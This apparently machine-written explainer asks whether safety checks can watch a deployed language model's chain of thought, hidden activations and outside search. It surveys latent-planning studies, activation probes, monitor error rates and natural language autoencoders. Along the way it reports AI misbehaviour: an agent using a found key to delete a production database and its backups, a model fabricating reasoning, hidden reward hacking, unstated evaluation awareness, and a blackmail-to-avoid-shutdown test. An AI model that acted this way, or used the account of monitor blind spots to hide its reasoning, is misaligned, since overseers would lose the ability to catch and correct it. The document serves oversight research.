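# Are safety checks on internal planning, search and hidden activations feasible in deployed language models?

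## Where can a deployed language model plan, and what could a check look at?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI deploy these models by running them on servers for the public to use. Increasingly, they deploy them as agents, whose output can include commands that a computer carries out. Agents can do damage, so the companies put safety checks around them. Many of these checks examine text: the user's request, the commands, the answer, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

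Text is convenient to check, but it may be getting less informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes from two admittedly imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Monitorability here means how well monitors can tell what a system is doing from the evidence available to them, which can also include the system's actions or the numbers inside the network.

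One example will serve throughout. A user tells an agent that the disk is nearly full and asks it to free some space. The largest folder on the disk, "snapshots", holds the user's only backups. Deleting the folder would satisfy the request as worded.

Something similar happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026) reports that Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in a test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to delete cloud storage that turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. The hosting company later restored the data, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage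 at 30 hours.

### One token through the network

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, such as "backup", the network looks up an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that typically has thousands of entries. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026) guesses that the largest current models have around 100 layers.

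Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "backup" can come to reflect the word "only" that stood before it. A feed-forward network then works on that one token's vector alone. Both parts write their results back by addition, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ computes

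$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token, so $h_{40}$ for the token "backup" is an activation. After the last layer, L, the network turns the vector into a prediction:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

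LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Substituting the first formula into itself, layer by layer, gives $h_L = h_0 + \sum_\ell (\Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}})$. The final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers added. A check can therefore copy the vector at layer 40, for example, and examine what has accumulated so far. It can also add a vector of its own there, and every later layer will then compute with the altered vector.

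To produce a whole answer, the serving software picks one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Attention lets the new pass use activations from earlier tokens, but each layer can read only what lower layers computed, for this token or for earlier ones. A result that first appears at layer 90 can therefore get back to layer 10 only by becoming a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to the working that a person jots down during a hard maths problem.

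*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which some layers run several times on the same token. If the reports are right, a single upward pass through the layers no longer describes every deployed model.

### Three places where a plan can form

Planning is most visible in the chain of thought. In the disk example, the model might write "the snapshots folder is the largest, so removing it is the fastest fix" and then issue the delete command. A monitor that reads this line before the command runs can stop the deletion. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone.

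The model might not write the line a monitor would look for. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning shows up in text. The model needs the text as working memory on hard tasks, and it tends to write its reasoning down even when a task is easier. Deleting a folder takes one short command and hardly any reasoning, so a monitor can rely only on that tendency, which varies from model to model. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found the new model less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

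An explanation written after the event is even weaker evidence. When the founder of PocketOS asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it answered that it had guessed instead of verifying. The model generated that answer afterwards from the conversation. The answer may be accurate, but it is not a record of the computation that led to the deletion.

A language model can also plan in its hidden activations. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) prompt a model with "Someone who handles financial records is", which it has to continue with "a" or "an". The correct choice, "an", depends on the next word, "accountant", which the model has not yet written. They call it latent planning when an internal representation of a later word or goal causes the model to produce that word or goal and also shapes the text leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) contrasts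 latent planning, which happens entirely in hidden activations, with chain of thought, whose written steps can be observed.

Both halves of the definition are necessary. If a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an outside program could easily predict its future tokens from its activations, but as Hanna and Ameisen point out, nothing in the task requires a plan. Similarly, while the agent in the disk example processes the folder listing, some activations will almost certainly represent a backup because the listing mentions one, but that does not make them a plan to delete it. To show a plan, a researcher has to change the representation and see the behaviour change.

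If a pattern in the activations reliably precedes destructive commands, a service can use it as a warning whether or not it causes them. But a pattern that is only correlated with the commands may stop predicting them when the model or the task changes, and nobody will know in advance when that will happen.

The third place is outside the network. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) separates methods that change how much a model computes internally from methods that sample several reasoning traces and combine them. The second kind needs a program that calls the model many times. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more elaborate versions, in which the program keeps a tree of partial reasoning traces, scores each one and makes further calls to develop the promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search is the best-known method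 of this kind. The scores guide the search on one problem and don't change the model itself.

To clear the disk, such a program might request eight clean-up plans and rank them by gigabytes freed. The plan that deletes the backups would come first. The program's code compares the plans, so none of them needs to mention the others. A monitor that read only the winning plan would miss why it won. The reason would be obvious from the program's log, which would contain the eight plans, their scores, and a scoring rule that didn't account for whether the files mattered.

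Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this runs in consumer products. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, says Google's system explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, but does not say what compares them. The boundary between planning inside the model and search outside it also moves over time. Wei and colleagues describe developers who train models on the best traces found by search. A model trained this way may need less outside search to reach the same plan.

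### Inspecting, constraining, and when to do either

At least in principle, a check can inspect what happens in each of the three places (by reading, scoring or logging it) and constrain it (by changing what happens next).

| Place | Inspecting | Constraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | A second model reads the reasoning and flags the line about the snapshots folder | The service blocks the delete command or replaces it with a safer one |
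| Activations | An activation probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, scores them as the agent works | The serving software changes activations during the forward pass, which is called steering |
| Outside search | The program logs every branch and its score | The program prunes any branch that deletes a backup |

Wherever a model plans, the plan does its damage through an action, and companies already check actions directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check in the company's coding agent. Before a risky command runs, a separate model judges whether the user authorised it. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to persuade the checker. One case from the company's incident log closely resembles the disk example. A user asked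 an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, since the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

Action checks are therefore the baseline that any check on hidden planning has to improve on. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It is not obvious that checking activations would help with that. An overeager agent is trying to do its job, so there is no hostile reasoning to find. A probe for deception could work perfectly and still not flag such an agent as it deleted backups. Checks on hidden states are more promising when the action looks ordinary and only the purpose behind it is bad.

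What a check can do depends as much on when it runs as on where it looks. Before release, researchers can spend days on one prompt, rerun it with altered activations, and use test cases whose right answers they know. On live traffic, a check runs once on each request, usually without a known right answer, while a user waits. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra at both stages. According to its safety overview, the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, and a monitoring system now covers all external use in which the model can call tools. The evaluation can keep a model from being deployed, but it cannot stop an individual bad command after deployment.

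Some checks on live traffic hold a command until they have finished, while others examine the log later. For PocketOS, a log review that began ten seconds after the command would have started one second too late.

### Four tests of feasibility

A check on planning is feasible in a deployed model if and only if the signal it relies on exists, the operator can access that signal, the check's error rate is tolerable, and the operator can afford to run it.

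Evidence that a signal exists usually comes from the laboratory. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal trace that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Finding a signal for one kind of misbehaviour is not evidence that another kind has one. In the disk example, someone would have to show that activations differ between an agent about to delete rubbish and an agent about to delete something the user needs, and the agent may not have distinguished between the two.

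What a check can examine depends on who runs the model and who runs any search around it. Reading activations requires white-box access, which means being able to read a model's activations or weights as well as its output. OpenAI has this access to its own models, and it added activation classifiers to its defences against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet normally receives only text. But if the firm uses outside search and wrote the search program itself, it can read and prune every branch without white-box access.

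A check's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Lowering one tends to raise the other. The fast first stage of Anthropic's action check flags 8.5 percent of harmless commands and misses 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines only the flagged commands, which lowers the false positive rate to 0.4 percent but raises the miss rate to 17 percent. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

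Whether 17 percent is tolerable depends on the alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, and the automatic check stopped 89 percent. The company was studying its own product, with planted commands in a test environment, but the gap is wide. A monitor can also perform worse with more evidence. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a monitor missed 19 percent of violations when it was given only the log of actions, and 51 percent when it was also given the full chain of thought.

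Safety checks require computing and memory and add delay, and all three grow with live traffic. Anthropic's two stages form a cascade, in which the second stage runs only on commands flagged by the first. The first stage screens every command and produces a single token, yes or no, while the second writes out its reasoning. Anthropic says the checks add a small number of tokens per command, and it has stopped charging subscribers on most of its plans for them. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external tool use and describes the computing required as significant.

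## Do language models plan ahead inside their activations?

Language models sometimes plan ahead, though usually not very far. Researchers have found that several models select a word before writing it and choose the words leading up to it to fit. Nearly all the evidence concerns rhymes and grammar, which are easy to study because researchers know the planned word and its position in advance.

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning has two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to produce a word at least two tokens ahead. In backward planning, the same representation shapes the text before that word so that the word can properly follow.

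When a model processes "Texas" in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, the model has planned forward. Planning in the full sense also requires backward planning, in which the represented goal influences the words that lead up to it. That is probably absent here, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was called. Backward planning is more worrying for safety because a model that could do it over long stretches could choose harmless-looking steps that make a harmful one possible.

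### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The two conditions come from a study of poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could do this without planning, if it chose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

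Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of which internal components influenced which others on a single prompt. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward parts of the first. It has far more units, but only a few are active at once. These units are called features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or rhyme sound. For one feed-forward network with input h, the transcoder computes

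$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where z is the list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and $\tilde{h}'$ approximates what the real feed-forward network would have output. The W and b terms are learned in training. Lindsey and colleagues used a version that spans layers and has 30 million features.

They build the graph for one prompt as follows:

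1. Run the model on the prompt and put the transcoder's features in place of the feed-forward networks.
2. Copy the attention patterns from the original run, and add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one.
3. Choose an output token, such as "rabbit", and calculate how much each active feature contributed to it and to the other features.
4. Delete the features and links that made little difference, then group related features by hand.
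5. Go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The graph for the couplet led back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green". They injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 percent of the time.

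Both conditions hold in the carrot couplet. A separate graph for the word "like" showed that the "rabbit" features promoted a comparison several words before "rabbit" itself, and suppressing those features changed that part of the line too. The steering changed the final word only when the researchers applied it at the newline. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder had no feature for the word it was planning.

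Two other cases in the study are closer to what a safety team would look for. In one, the model received a hard maths problem and a suggested answer, and worked backwards from that answer, making up an intermediate value in its chain of thought that would lead there. In the other, researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to these biases cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent.

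The most interpretable of the bias features was active in all 100 short chats on which the researchers tested it, whatever the topic. An auditor could take this as evidence that the model had a hidden goal, but the feature would be useless as an alarm on live traffic because it would go off in every conversation.

### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Their published successes are existence proofs, so we can't use them to estimate how often the model plans.

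Copying the attention patterns is convenient, but the resulting graph can show what information attention moved without explaining why the model attended to that place. In the maths case, it could not show why the model had used the suggested answer at all, which is probably what a reviewer would most want to know.

The transcoder can also reproduce the model's output through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose true computation was known. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model arrived at it. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models. This is a problem for research on planning, where the dispute is about the intermediate steps, and it makes interventions on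 the original model stronger evidence than the diagrams.

Attribution graphs are research tools. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and an agent's session can run to many thousands of words. Lindsey and colleagues caution that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### From "accountant" to "an"

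Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on it. Hanna and Ameisen applied the approach to five models from the open Qwen-3 family. These range from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 14 billion (14B) parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

The simplest case studied is the choice between "a" and "an" before "accountant". In the 14B model, the description of someone who handles financial records activates a feature for "accountant" at the word "is". That feature activates others that promote the same word, and these activate features for choosing the article. The model then writes "an", followed by "accountant".

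All five model sizes wrote "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, but "a" is the more common article and a model can get it right by default. Cases that need "an" are a better test. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an" in those cases, the 4B and 8B models did better, and only the 14B model passed 80 percent. Failure to work out the coming word doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors, because in a related test with "is" and "are", some of them got the subtraction right and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

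To test for causation, Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero in examples a model got right and multiplied them by five in examples it got wrong. Zeroing them made "an" less likely where it was correct. Multiplying them greatly improved performance on the failed "an" cases, even in the 4B and 8B models. Cases that needed "a" barely changed, presumably because the model doesn't need a plan to write its default article.

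The result has two possible explanations other than planning. The "accountant" feature might happen to point in a direction that directly raises the score of "an". To test this, the researchers repeated the intervention with all other features frozen. The effect became much weaker, so most of it had passed through other features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1" in a sentence about dogs, where the 14B model also planned. The Spanish version, with "el" and "la", worked less well.

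All these tasks involve planning only one word past the next. To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, but it seemed to begin most second lines without a planned ending. Near the end of the line, it attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the rhyme sound. When the researchers steered the models by suppressing that sound and strengthening another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in roughly 40 percent of cases, so the sound controlled the ending. But the steered models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original wording as from the wording they had produced under steering, which suggests that the new wording did not prepare for the new rhyme.

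The few exceptions included some circuits in the 14B model with a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering with such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a whole phrase leading up to the feature's word, more often in the larger models. But these features appeared in a small minority of couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14B model.

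### A wider test, with a different answer

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found more. They dispensed with transcoders, which take days of computing to train even for a modest model, and tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1B to 32B parameters. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they compared its average activations at the end of first lines of each kind:

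$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

They then added s to the residual stream at one token of a new couplet. For each of ten rhyme families, they used 85 lines to estimate the averages and 20 to test the result, with 50 completions per test line. In one couplet, about a house built of "reddish brick", steering changed the ending from "enduring every trick" to enduring "sun and rain". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

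To look for backward planning, the researchers gave the model only the second line, without its last word, and asked it to supply one. The model could no longer see what the line was supposed to rhyme with, so it could infer the right sound only from the line's wording. All the models produced that sound more often than chance. They completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as reliably as they completed ordinary lines with the old one.

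Steering also changed answers to questions. When Maar and colleagues steered a model from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a", the article tended to change before the noun appeared, in all 23 models. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and present in models from 1B parameters up.

These findings probably differ from the largely negative result on Qwen-3's couplets partly because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while they compared the two wordings, so the steering could have supplied the rhyme with either wording. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, which makes a weak contribution from the wording easier to detect. A weak effect is also enough to produce a score above chance. Both groups find that planning gets stronger with model size, and a weak tendency in small models is compatible with both sets of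 results. Still, results on two simple tasks don't justify the word "universal".

### Encoded information and used information

Much of the older evidence for planning comes from probes trained to predict a model's later text from its activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that text, but not that the model uses it.

*Where's the Plan?* tests for planning by comparing what a probe can find in a model's activations with what the model uses. It first trains linear probes to predict the last word of a couplet from activations at earlier tokens. On ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. They did far better on couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested, probes predicted the rhyme distinctly better from the newline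 than from the first token of the second line.

The second part uses activation patching. The researchers run the model on two first lines with different rhyme sounds, copy the activation at one layer and token from one run into the other, and check which rhyme the model then produces. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the newline activation at layer 33 switched 63 percent of completions to the other rhyme. This estimate is very uncertain (48 to 78 percent) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the newline activation had almost no effect at any layer. Those models depended on the last word of the first line throughout.

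Llama-3.1-70B encodes the coming rhyme at the newline, where a probe can read it, but the model hardly uses the information stored there. An operator who edited that activation to change the rhyme would fail, even with an accurate probe. The difference between models seems real, since Maar and colleagues, using steering, also found a pronounced effect at the newline in only two of their model types, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

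Activations can contain information that the model never uses, because attention copies a great deal between positions. The activations at a newline that attends to the word "fright" will carry traces of its sound whether or not any later computation uses them. A probe can also infer a word that the model hasn't selected. Given activations that represent "carrot" and "grab it", a sufficiently flexible classifier might learn to predict "rabbit" on its own. Patching avoids both problems because it tests whether the model's output depends on the activation.

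In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers found that five attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Changing only what passed along that route produced 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Because the circuit is so small, an operator would know where to look for a planned rhyme. But it was found in one model on one task. Maar and colleagues found that the heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the same model answers questions.

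Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, define planning differently, as the presence of information about upcoming text that can be decoded from the activations. They tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from activations at the paragraph breaks in text by Llama 3.2 3B. Their better method scored 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph, compared with 0.50 for a model shown the paragraph's first five tokens and 0.20 for a model shown nothing. The activations clearly contain information about what is coming, mostly its general subject. That doesn't establish a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, and the same caution applies to tools that put activations into words.

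Gemma-2-9B also showed little sign of long-range preparation, and appeared to take up its next topic when it reached the paragraph break. Text decoded from tokens before the break had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the next paragraph, compared with 0.48 for text decoded at the break itself.

### Alternatives, look-ahead and search

A planner in the stronger sense compares several courses of action before it commits to one. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in small models that they trained for the purpose. They compressed groups of activations into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between them:

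$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This measure is zero if knowing code A doesn't help predict code B, and it grows as each code predicts the other better. Code A summarises the model's computation on the prompt, and code B summarises the model's state just before it writes some later token.

How far ahead the information reached depended on the task. With sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code had about a fifth as much information about the model's state ten tokens later as about its state at the first token. In another task, the model was given a shuffled list of links between numbered points and had to find a route from point 1 to point 2. The information persisted along the route, and on short routes there was even more of it for the second intermediate point than for the first, as one would expect if the model worked back from the goal.

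Each of these puzzles had two correct routes and a decoy. For short puzzles that the model solved, its activations on the prompt had 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't take as about the decoy. For longer puzzles, the ratio was 1.45. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness, but they don't treat this mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They also did not intervene on the activations. A model that marked every point connected to the goal would produce the same kind of result without comparing routes.

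Evidence from games comes closer to the everyday meaning of planning. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that a chess-playing network represents its best future moves and that these representations influence its current move. Other researchers have studied how networks learn to plan in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto target squares in which one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In both cases, the ability came from training rather than explicit programming.

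Training a network to win games strongly rewards looking ahead, and researchers know which future moves would be good, so they know what to search for. The Sokoban networks are also recurrent, meaning they run the same layers repeatedly and can improve a plan as they go. Most language models make only one pass through their layers per token. Pretraining also rewards planning less, because it supplies the correct preceding text at every step. For example, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage more planning, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

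None of these studies has shown rollouts like those in tree search inside a general language model. A rollout simulates how a plan would continue, to judge where it would lead. In the disk example, the model would have to represent deleting the snapshots folder, work out internally that the user would have no backups, do the same for another folder, and choose by comparing the outcomes. To show this, researchers would have to find the simulated outcomes and show that changing one of them changes the choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" active together, but there is no evidence that it drafted a line for each and compared the drafts. The chess result concerns future moves, but in a specialised network rather than a general language model.

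Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), cited by Maar and colleagues, argue that a system which spends constant time on each token can't do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues answer that simpler, heuristic planning remains possible, and that is enough for a rhyme. The constant-time argument counts against a large search within a single forward pass, but it is weaker against a search spread over many tokens, or over the repeated layers of a model with recurrent depth.

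The lack of a positive finding is also weak evidence. The planning experiments covered Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and open models of at most 70B parameters, mostly on rhymes and short sentences. If planning continues to increase with scale, the models most likely to plan are those whose activations outside researchers cannot inspect.

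## Can hidden activations be turned into something a reviewer can read?

Hidden activations can be made partly readable. Anthropic's researchers can now turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, or into a ranked list of words, without deciding beforehand what to look for. In audits before release, these readings have revealed things that the models never wrote down. They also contain invented details, so auditors treat them as leads and look for confirmation elsewhere.

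Such tools are attractive because a reviewer often doesn't know what question to ask. If the agent in the disk example deletes the snapshots folder, it may have missed that the folder held the only backups, represented that fact and deleted the folder anyway, or treated the task as a test with no real consequences. A probe can detect one of these only if somebody thought to train it to. An attribution graph might distinguish between them, but that would take hours of work.

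### Translating an activation into English and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models to work together as an autoencoder, which compresses hidden activations into English text and then rebuilds them from that text. Both models start as copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers take an activation h from one layer of the target, usually about two-thirds of the way up.
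2. The verbalizer receives h inside a fixed prompt, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes an explanation z.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the same layer, reads only z and outputs its estimate of the activation, R(z).
4. Training adjusts both models to bring R(z) closer to h.

The quantity to minimise, and the score that the researchers report, are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

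where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is what a reconstructor would get by always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The reconstructor learns from the error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a closer reconstruction.

Unmodified copies of the target model write nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. Training on these lists brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

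The objective doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. The two models could satisfy it with a private code, and in some early runs without the preliminary training, the explanations turned into garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished versions for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

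False statements can still survive training, because a nearly right statement may produce nearly the right numbers. On a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it can draw its own inferences. Given an activation that represents "delete" and "backup", it could write a plausible account of an agent covering up damage, even if nothing in the activation concerned a cover-up. An innocent explanation isn't conclusive either, because the verbalizer's text misses 20 to 40 percent of the variance.

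### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations from well before the switch repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are strong confirmation because they existed independently of the tool.

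The most important finding concerned evaluation awareness, which is when a model represents its situation as a test. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in deployment. Auditors used to detect evaluation awareness mainly from the model's written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model judge whether any explanation described the situation as an evaluation. If at least one did, they counted the whole transcript as showing evaluation awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97 percent of them.

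By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's written output never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems.

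To estimate the background rate, the researchers ran the same procedure on 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code. It flagged two of them (4 percent), both of which were about designing evaluations. On ordinary claude.ai conversations, the share was below 1 percent. With only 50 Claude Code transcripts, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. The SWE-bench Verified result is clearly above that range, but a result of 6 percent would fall within it.

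The percentages are also hard to interpret because one explanation in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test once in every thousand explanations, about 5 percent of transcripts would be wrongly flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, and don't take a score of 20 percent to mean that the model is 20 percent confident it is being tested.

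Nobody can observe directly whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this. They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness on six evaluations, and the measured share moved in the expected direction on all six. This check is partly circular, because steering adds a "this is a test" pattern to the same activations that the verbalizer then reads. It shows that the verbalizer can report the pattern when it is present, but not that the pattern was there before steering. Rewriting the prompts to look less like tests is a more independent check. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. The measured share fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

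The tool also missed suspicions that the model had written out. In a simulated office where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, suspicions of a test appeared more often in the model's responses than in the explanations. Sampling only fifty tokens from a response of thousands can't be the whole reason, because explanations of the tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either.

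### Which parts of an explanation to believe

A reviewer can check an invented quotation against the transcript, but can't check an invented motive that way, and the motive is usually what the reviewer cares about. The researchers found that claims about the general theme were true more often than names and quotations, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout further training.

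Editing an explanation is one way to test whether it describes something the model uses. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet from the earlier poetry experiments, and the explanation at the newline mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6. The explanation therefore described something that affected the rhyme, but not everything that determined it.

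To test how much natural language autoencoders help auditors, Anthropic gave automated auditors a version of the model described earlier that exploits biases in reward models and had also learned to conceal this. Without access to the training data, auditors with the autoencoders identified the underlying motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts, but auditors with other tools did so in less than 3 percent. The choice of layer also mattered. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer near the middle mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual quirks but not what they had in common.

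### A fixed dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder has much less room for invention. It resembles the transcoders described earlier, but it reconstructs the same activation that it reads:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ is its strength, which is usually zero. Once the autoencoder is trained, finding the strengths takes a small calculation and doesn't require generating any text.

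A person or another model has to label each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly, and the label may be wrong. The dictionary also has gaps. A concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training data may have no feature of its own, and a reviewer would see no sign that anything was missing.

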